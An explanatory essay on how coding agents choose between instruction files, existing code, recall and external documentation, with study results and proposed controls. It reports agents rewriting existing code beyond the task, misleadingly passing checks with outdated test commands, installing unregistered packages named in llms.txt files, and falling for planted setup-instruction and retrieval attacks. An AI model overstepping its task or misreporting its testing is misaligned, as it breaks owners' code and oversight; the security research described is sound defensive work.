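Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each project's code consistently used one set of conventions, and its instruction file required the opposite ones. For example, the file might require progress messages to use Python's `print` function when every existing module used the `logging` library. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, and for each kind the code and the file swapped conventions in some projects so that a model's own preferences wouldn't favor either source.

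The researchers had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, add each feature twice. Both agents then repeated the work with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it, and to report each conflict. There were 320 runs in total.

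| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

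Across both agents, 90.1% of choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code when the sentence was absent. With the sentence, 91.4% matched the code.

Claude Code usually followed the file even though it had noticed the conflict. In one reply, it said the existing modules went against CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time, so the outdated price rule in the booking site's file might not have misled it.

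Codex CLI did more damage. In the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one, it replaced a data type that the tests needed to import. An agent asked to add one page to the booking site could break the payment code in the same way.

In the same study that treated recall and reading as substitutes, Mohammadi and colleagues had already found that agents follow written standards over code. They gave agents an engineering standard and working code that contradicted it. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision. When the researchers reversed the setup so the standard required the worse practice, the agents still followed it, even calculating money with floating-point numbers.

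They then measured what an outdated standard costs, using ten trials for each condition and 3,385 decisions in total.

| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better form |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| Code alone | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 0% |

Deleting a bad standard is therefore better than keeping it, but correcting it helped about three times as much in this test. Agents that had only the code usually didn't copy its conventions.

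### Why the file outranks the code

Xu and Wu attribute this behavior to how an agent receives the two sources. The harness adds the instruction file to the conversation as a user message, and Claude Code also adds a note that these instructions override the model's default behavior. The model receives the code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, which helps protect agents from prompt injections in web pages and files. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own.

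This ranking causes trouble when an instruction file describes the code. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it may only record what the code did when someone wrote the line. If the code later changes, the outdated line still outranks it, because the line counts as an instruction and the code counts as tool output.

If this explanation is right, agents should follow the file even after they notice the conflict, and an instruction that favors the code should reverse their choice. Xu and Wu found both. The emphatic note in Claude Code isn't necessary for agents to follow the file, because Codex CLI adds no such note and followed the file slightly more often.

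But the experiment didn't vary how the outdated rule reached the model. A more direct test would deliver the same rule once as an instruction and once inside an ordinary file. Without that test, we can't rule out that agents follow the rule partly because a plain statement is clearer than a pattern they have to infer from code.

### When the code is what should change

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied projects in which new code was supposed to differ from old code. Four agents, two using Claude models and two using GPT models, each added an endpoint (an address where a program answers requests) to a small web application. Every task allowed two working designs, such as returning an ID as a number or as text.

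When the application had no similar code to copy, the agents chose the same design in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints used the opposite design, the agents copied that design in 359 of 360 runs. No document disagreed with the code in this test, so the result need not contradict the earlier studies. The prompt also told the agents to follow the existing conventions, much as Xu and Wu's extra sentence did. That instruction may help explain why the code influenced these agents so much more than it influenced the agents given only code in Mohammadi and colleagues' test.

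The agents also mostly copied the code closest to their task. They adopted a design in 347 of 360 runs when the three endpoints for the same kind of data used it, but in 13 of 360 when it was used by three endpoints for a different kind of data. If the booking site returns errors in one format for bookings and another for payments, an agent adding a bookings page will probably copy the bookings format, even if the team now prefers the payments format.

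The researchers then asked for a design that none of the existing endpoints used. They tested several kinds of guidance with two of the agents and two of the design choices.

| Guidance in the task description | Runs that worked and used the new design |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the new design | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
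| Both | 60 of 60 |

The rule worked just as well in an instruction file, succeeding in all 60 runs of a separate test. In four real open-source projects, it raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

These results also suggest that agents follow written rules only partly because of ranking. The code example and the rule had the same rank because both arrived in the task description, but the rule worked much more reliably. Nearly all of the difference came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded in 8 of 30 runs with the example and in all 30 with the rule. The rule also had the advantage of including a statement that it took priority over the existing code, which the example lacked.

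In both studies, agents usually followed a written rule over the code. Xu and Wu counted this as a mistake because they had made the file outdated, while Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success because the rule expressed what the team now wanted. An agent may not be able to tell which situation it is in from the rule and the code alone, so neither documents nor code should always take precedence.

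Xu and Wu's sentence could therefore do harm in a project partway through a planned change, because it would lead the agent to copy the code the team is trying to replace. They tested it only in projects where the file was the outdated source.

Unfinished changes of this kind seem to be common. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 (18%) of these rules on the day someone wrote them. For 26 of the 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One project banned a library from its business code, which imported it in 107 places. Another banned a library for building web pages and explained that the team was removing it. Imports of that library had fallen from 132 to 74 by the end of the study.

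Such rules often describe the program a team wants to have. The researchers conclude that instruction files are useful for finding one's way around the code but less reliable about the rules it follows. They suggest that teams write down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, so an agent can see why the code doesn't follow the rule.

Dates can also help show whether a rule is outdated. If the booking site's price rule was written in March and the developer switched the application to whole cents in June, the rule is probably outdated. A rule written after the switch may describe a change that the team still wants to make. The repository's version history normally contains both dates, but they are only a rough guide because someone may have copied an old line into a new file.

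Sometimes the code is broken. Suppose CLAUDE.md requires the staff page to be open only to the office network, but the nginx configuration lacks that restriction. An agent that followed the configuration would leave the page open to other networks. The agent should report the conflict, whichever file is newer.

### Outdated commands and paths

An agent that uses an outdated path usually gets an error, which gives it a chance to recover, but an agent that follows an outdated convention may not. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three real outdated lines from open-source projects. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with the relevant line outdated, corrected or removed, in 732 runs total.

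| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| The location of a file that the tasks didn't need | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. But the outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents had sent its output through a program such as `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. The shell therefore reported whether `tail` had succeeded, and the harness recorded a success.

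In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet always ran real tests later, but it needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command. On the rebuilt booking server, an agent that paid less attention to the output could report that it had tested the payment code when it hadn't. Bash's `pipefail` option would prevent this error because it makes the shell report a failure if any command in the pipeline fails.

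The agents rarely reported the outdated lines. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 ended with a reply that mentioned the problem. None of those replies suggested correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The task was only to fix a bug, so the agents weren't disobeying, but the outdated lines remained for the next session. An explicit request may be enough to change this, since both agents in Xu and Wu's experiment reported conflicts in every run with the extra sentence requesting it.

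Correcting an outdated line prevented all use of the old path, but removing the line was less effective. When the steps for adding a component were removed, the agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. When the test command was removed, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

### Install commands for packages nobody had registered

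Agents also read documentation from outside companies. Many websites now publish an *llms.txt* file, which summarizes the site and lists its important pages for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had generated two thirds of them, so many site owners may never have read theirs closely.

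Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 web domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. The researchers found 8,265 llms.txt files, counting the longer version called llms-full.txt. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or web domain. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, names the researcher as Alon Hertz and reports that the 120 files contained 227 install commands.

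The researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when someone installed them. Within an hour, they received a response from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. According to Heaton, the packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research.

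Only about 1.5% of the files had this problem. The number of installations also doesn't show how often agents obey such commands, because nobody counted the agents that read the files and installed nothing. Still, the finding shows that the usual advice to take package names from official documentation can fail, since these pages were official and an attacker could have claimed the names in them.

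TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons for the unclaimed names, including abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that an AI system made up. In that last case, a package that one model hallucinated becomes part of a company's official instructions, which gives other agents good reason to believe it exists.

Checking whether the packages existed would have caught these names before the researchers registered them, but not afterward. The package's age would be a better clue. If a company's page has recommended a package since March but the package first appeared in August, it probably isn't the one the company meant.

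TechRadar suggests that companies clean up their documentation and that agents stop treating it as commands to run. Agents can't fully follow that advice when they install software, because installation pages are meant to provide commands. A harness could instead let the agent propose a command from the page, then check who owns the package before running it.

An attacker who can edit a company's documentation could tamper with its setup commands. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found that none of the 110 hosting-industry sites with an llms.txt file had a control that would detect a change to it.

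### Recall as a warning signal

Recall can help an agent notice that a document may be wrong. Suppose the payment company's llms.txt file gives the package name `payconnect-tools`, but the model recalls `payconnect`. The company may have renamed its package after the model's training, or the file may be wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, but it gives the agent a reason to check who owns each package.

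A rough calculation shows how much weight such a disagreement deserves. Suppose 2% of the lines in a document are wrong, which is close to Ghimire and Damian's estimate for paths. Suppose also that the model's recall disagrees with 80% of the wrong lines and 10% of the correct ones. When recall and the document disagree, the probability that the document is wrong is

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

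When an agent's recall disagrees with the document, the document is seven times as likely to be wrong, which easily justifies a quick check. But the document is still right about six times in seven, so an agent that always sided with its recall would usually be wrong.

The result depends mostly on how often recall disagrees with correct lines, which varies with the kind of fact. The figures below are invented and hold the other two assumptions constant.

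| Kind of fact | How often recall disagrees with a correct line | Probability that the line is wrong after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged for many years | 1% | 62% |
| Changes occasionally | 10% | 14% |
| Newer than the model's training | 80% | 2% |

In the last row, recall conflicts with correct and incorrect lines equally often, so a conflict doesn't help the agent tell whether a line is wrong. DeepSeek was in roughly this position when it rejected correct version numbers from the registry because it didn't recognize them. Even for facts that haven't changed in years, the document would be right in more than a third of conflicts, so the agent should still check before overruling it.

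Recall and a document can agree and both be wrong. For example, a model may have learned an outdated command from the same tutorials that a company copied into its documentation. A model also can't recall a problem that was discovered after its training ended, as with the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for weeks after its release.

A hostile document may invent a reason to think the model's recall is out of date. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) found that one short planted passage of this kind could lead models to reject a correct answer, and that defenses that compared documents with the model's own knowledge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When a document and the agent's recall disagree, the agent therefore needs evidence independent of both. For the payment package, that could be the registry's ownership record together with the manifest from the old server.

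## Default rules for choosing a source

The agent rebuilding the booking site uses thousands of facts, and checking each one takes time. A lookup is worth its cost when

(e_recall − e_source) × L > c

Here e_recall is the probability that the recalled fact is wrong, and e_source is the probability that the agent still gets it wrong after looking it up. L is the loss from an error, and c measures the resources the lookup uses. e_source must include the agent's mistakes in using the source, since a model can read the right documentation and still write the old parameter.

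Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent condition for tools in general in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. A model should call a tool only if the gain in reliability exceeds the extra cost relative to the value of a correct answer.

### When a lookup pays

The GitHub address figures in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* fit this rule well. For five recent projects, agents gave the wrong address 99.1% of the time without a web search and 6.6% of the time with one. For old, famous projects, models without tools were wrong 0.9% of the time.

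| Time lost to a wrong address | Expected saving, recent project | Expected saving, old project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 56 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 1 hour | 56 minutes | 32 seconds |

The search is worthwhile if a wrong address would waste more than 11 seconds for a recent project, or more than about 19 minutes for an old one.

A wrong download address can waste more time if nobody notices the error. If the address doesn't exist, the download fails and the agent tries again. But if it leads to an attacker's copy, the firm could spend days replacing stolen passwords, so a ten-second search could be worthwhile even for an old project.

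The agents chose when to search, so the true gap may be smaller. Even if it were half as big, a search would still be worthwhile for a recent project in every row of the table.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) instead discounts an answer's value for the delay that retrieval causes. If a fraction γ of a correct answer's value remains after the delay, the model should retrieve when γ times its accuracy with retrieval is at least its accuracy without it. With the same figures, searching would be worthwhile for a recent project even if it used up 99% of the answer's value, but for an old project only if it used up at most 0.9%.

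### When the agent can't tell which case it is in

A request to "clone librepods" doesn't include the project's age. Let p be the share of requested projects that are recent. The average saving from a search is then

[0.925p + 0.009(1 − p)] × L

If a wrong address wastes ten minutes, this exceeds ten seconds once p is above about 0.8%. So if even one project in 100 is recent, an agent that can't tell which ones are recent should search for all of them. An unnecessary search wastes ten seconds, while skipping a necessary one loses more than nine minutes on average.

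This result depends on searches being reliable for old projects. If searches were wrong 6.6% of the time for those too, they would do worse than recall, and p would have to be above 7.5%. Searches are probably more accurate than that for famous projects, since some of the errors for recent projects came from the shared name `antigravity-manager`.

Always searching can require more searches than letting the model decide when to search, but it scored at least as well for all seven models tested in *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The test used 500 questions about people, places and other things mentioned in real chats. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without searching, 0.72 when it chose and 0.76 when it always searched. Mistral's model never chose to search and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when it always searched.

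GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. Searching only when it helped would have raised the score to 0.94, so searching must also have made some good answers worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, always searching made 154 answers more factually accurate and 56 less so.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics. Access to a Python tool raised the average accuracy of six leading models from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard problems but lowered it from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy ones. Part of each change may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the problems by how well each model had done without the tool. A model also can't work out the latest version of a package by reasoning, as it can a sum.

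Looking things up is therefore a sensible default when installing software. The operator should choose the exceptions in advance, by kind of fact, because models are poor judges of when they need to look something up. Good exceptions are facts that haven't changed for many years and would cause an immediately obvious error if recalled wrongly, such as the command for listing a folder.

### Defaults for six questions

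The following defaults are proposals, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Question | First source | Check | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the package or repository called? | The project's manifest or the vendor's own page | The owner, the age and the registry it comes from | Don't install it; show the owner both candidates |
| Which version? | The lockfile for a restoration; the registry for a new package or an upgrade | Known vulnerabilities, the waiting period and a test build | Report the problem before changing a restored version; for an upgrade, use the newest version that passes and record why |
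| What should the file contain? | Version control, a backup or the vendor's published file | Its digest or signature, then a test of what the file is supposed to do | Don't use a file that fails verification; if it fails the test, change only the lines responsible |
| What state is the machine in? | A command run now | A second reading just before the change | Use the new reading and revise the plan; treat a timeout as unknown |
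| How does this project normally do things? | The existing code closest to the task | The instruction file | Follow the code and report the conflict, but ask first if it affects security |
| What is supposed to change? | The owner's request or a recorded decision | The dates of the decision and the code | Follow a current decision; ask if its status is unclear |

The first row has the strongest evidence, because searching made such a large difference to repository addresses. The ownership check is necessary because a name can exist and still be wrong, and some of the names in Churilov's tests had previously hosted malware. People make these mistakes too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that developers download a placeholder called `sklearn` about 1.7 million times a month when they mean `scikit-learn`. Manifests can also be wrong, and the same paper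 reports that `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular package `tqdm`, appears in over 960 Python requirements files on GitHub.

Sharma and colleagues found that agents chose few outdated versions when they used a command that queries the registry. Their experiment covered only new projects, so the lockfile part of that row is based on the purpose of a restoration.

The test in the file row matters because having the right text isn't enough, as Ashik and colleagues found with library documentation. The advice to change only the necessary lines comes from the *HerAgent* experiment, where patching worked better than rewriting.

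The machine-state row has the least experimental support. It is based mainly on incidents such as Gemini CLI moving files into a folder that didn't exist.

The last two rows can conflict when a team is replacing its old code, so the one-sentence rule about following the code isn't always safe. Xu and Wu suggest separating rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, so the agent should obey it. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so the agent can check whether it is still true. Many real lines could be either. "Store prices as decimal numbers" might describe the old code or set a goal for the new code, so the agent may have to ask.

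### When the original is missing

If last month's backup of the nginx configuration is unreadable, the agent should try the following sources in order before writing a new one itself.

1. Restore the file from version control or another backup.
2. Fetch a copy from whoever publishes the file, and verify it.
3. Rebuild the file from its source.
4. Ask the owner.
5. Write a reconstruction.

Restoring comes first because it also recovers local changes. A vendor's published copy lacks those changes, but it includes details an agent might not think of. These two should be reversed when the agent needs a vendor's current installer, since the copy in the firm's repository may be years old.

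Rebuilding works for files that a program generates. For instance, the payment company's component might have public source code, and the firm might have a script that writes its nginx configuration, though a configuration written by hand has no source to rebuild from.

Asking the owner comes fourth because few owners can recite a whole configuration file. But the owner may know of a copy on an old laptop, so if they are available, the agent should ask at the start whether a copy exists.

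If all of this fails, a reconstruction may be the only way to get the site running. It should have a label so that nobody mistakes it for the original. The label could be a comment at the top of the file:

```
# RECONSTRUCTION written by an agent on 2026-12-05
# Replaces: nginx configuration for the booking site (backup unreadable)
# From application settings: port 8000
# From the owner: staff page open to the office network only
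# Guessed: upload limit of 20 MB
# Tested: booking page loads; staff page refuses outside visitors
```

The line marked "Guessed" is probably the most useful. If customers can't upload photos next week, the owner will know where to look first. Without the label, later agents might also read the upload limit as the firm's decision and copy it elsewhere.

The Open Source Security Foundation's security guide (OpenSSF, 2025) quotes similar advice from the French and German cybersecurity agencies, which suggest that flagging AI-generated code and documenting the tools used could help with security testing and audits.

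The agent should also keep the reconstruction separate from what remains of the original. A damaged backup may still contain readable lines, and someone may recover the rest later. With nginx, the agent has to store the old file outside the folders nginx loads, or nginx may try to load both versions.

The tests should be based on the owner's needs, because an agent that misunderstood the task can write a test that passes for the wrong reason. For the booking site, someone should make a booking, upload a photo, try the staff page from outside the office, and restart the server to see whether everything comes back. If the original turns up, the agent can compare it with the reconstruction line by line and then restore the original.

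### Making the agent follow the rules

An operator can put these rules in a prompt, but several other controls don't depend on the model's cooperation.

| Control | What it does well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or instruction file | Covers questions of judgment, such as which convention to follow | The model ignores it or applies it only sometimes |
| Strict package-manager mode | Refuses packages that don't match the lockfile or have no recorded digest | The agent uses another command or regenerates the lockfile |
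| Hook | Checks every write or command of a given kind | The hook can't read an unusual file, or the agent takes a route it doesn't cover |
| Permissions | Makes a dangerous action impossible | The operator grants more access than the task needs |
| Human review | Can catch a valid change that the owner didn't want | The reviewer is tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the package |

OpenSSF's guide has the most detailed public example of a prompt for this purpose. Its sample text includes instructions to use the official package manager, prefer the latest stable release, verify important downloads with a digest or signature, and identify container images by digest instead of by a tag that can change. Balter and Wheeler (2025) announced the guide in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, where they explain that the results depend heavily on what the user asks for. According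 to the guide, its recommendations are based on expert opinion and the literature, and users should include only the parts relevant to their project.

Some of these instructions are easier to follow than others. An agent can use the official package manager by running a particular command, but it may not be able to obey "Do not add dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated", because an invented name looks normal to the model that invented it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that telling models to avoid vulnerable versions made almost no difference. "Look up the owner before installing a new package" would be a better instruction than "avoid suspicious packages". The guide's preference for the latest release also needs an exception for restorations.

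Coding agents can become less likely to follow even a simple instruction as a session goes on. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment and checked the results of 1,650 sessions. The length of the instruction file, the position of the rule and the number of files had no detectable effect on compliance. But each additional function in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance. If the decline were steady, an agent that started at 95% compliance would be at about 91% ten functions later. The real decline was uneven and varied by task, and the results for a trivial comment may not apply to more important rules. Still, they suggest that shortening the file or moving a rule to the top won't guarantee that the agent follows it.

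Bagmar and Saraf compared prompts with hooks more directly. They hid attacks in the setup instructions of ordinary-looking projects and asked agents to install everything. Most agents caught obvious misspellings but often missed plausible ones such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Nearly all accepted packages from an untrusted registry.

Changing the harness while keeping the same model had a large effect, but the direction depended on where the untrusted registry was. When the registry was on the local machine, the agent caught it in 10 of 10 runs with the first harness and 9 of 30 with the second. When it was at an outside web address, the agent caught it in none of 10 runs with the first harness and all 10 with the second.

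Security prompts helped only with the risk they named. In one comparison, a prompt about versions raised the number of runs that caught a vulnerable version from 2 of 10 to all 10. The researchers also built a hook that checked names, sources and versions before each installation, and it caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. None of the four harnesses they tested included such a check.

YUL, the hook for outdated versions, also worked when the model followed bad instructions. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code tried to add it, and the hook blocked the edit.

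Package managers have some strict modes. `npm ci` installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the manifest and lockfile disagree. With `--require-hashes`, pip refuses any package that has no digest in the requirements file. These modes suit the booking site, which has a lockfile from before the crash. They help less with choosing a new package, because the first digest the agent records may belong to the wrong package. The agent could also run `npm install`, which can change the lockfile, and then pass the `npm ci` check with the changed lockfile.

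Permissions can close that gap. During a restoration, the agent's account could be allowed to read the lockfile but not change it. A firewall that allows downloads only from approved registries would block most of the source attacks that the agents missed. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own hooks, and it rarely needs a token that can delete a database.

Human review works best when people don't have to do it often. By default, Claude Code shows the user a command and asks for approval, but people tire of approving routine commands. Developers also judge packages by reputation instead of reading the code, according to research cited by Bagmar and Saraf. An operator could reserve review for cases where a person has information the agent lacks, such as conflicts between sources, new packages, deletions and reconstructions.

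### Objections to looking things up by default

Most lookups in server work cost little, although cost is the most obvious objection to them. A single lockfile can supply hundreds of names and versions, and the harness can save registry responses for the rest of the session. Web searches cost more, but in Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 searched the web on about a third of the 500 questions, and the searches cost at most $5.80 in total.

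Better judgment about when a tool is needed could further reduce the number of tool calls. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of open models. For most models, the classifiers predicted the need for a tool better than the model's own statements did. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer solutions with fewer tool calls, which cut its calls by 82.8% and slightly improved its accuracy. An operator who uses a commercial model generally can't do either, so a fixed list of exceptions is more practical.

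Some machines have no internet connection, perhaps because they are half-built or the owner keeps them isolated. The agent can still use manual pages, the files on the installation disk, the digests in the lockfile and any packages the operator copied in advance. If none of these has the answer, the agent has to wait or rely on recall. Waiting makes sense if a mistake would be hard to undo. Otherwise the agent can use the recalled fact, record it as unverified, and check it when the connection returns.

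Relying on a single registry also has risks, since it can go down, return outdated results or distribute malware. Adding a second registry may increase the risk. For example, pip's `--extra-index-url` option makes pip consider packages from both registries, which allows the attack that Alex Birsan used against companies with private packages. Bagmar and Saraf found this option in over 5,500 README files. A safer backup is a mirror of the same registry, with lockfile digests to check whether its files match the ones the firm used before. The mirror won't protect against a malicious new release, because it will probably copy that too.

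The last objection is that fixed rules could make an agent less adaptable. An unusual machine may need an older version or a different service file, and a hook that accepted only the official answer would block these choices. The hook therefore needs to allow exceptions backed by evidence, such as a failed build, and the agent should record each one where the owner will see it. A recalled version number would not justify an exception.
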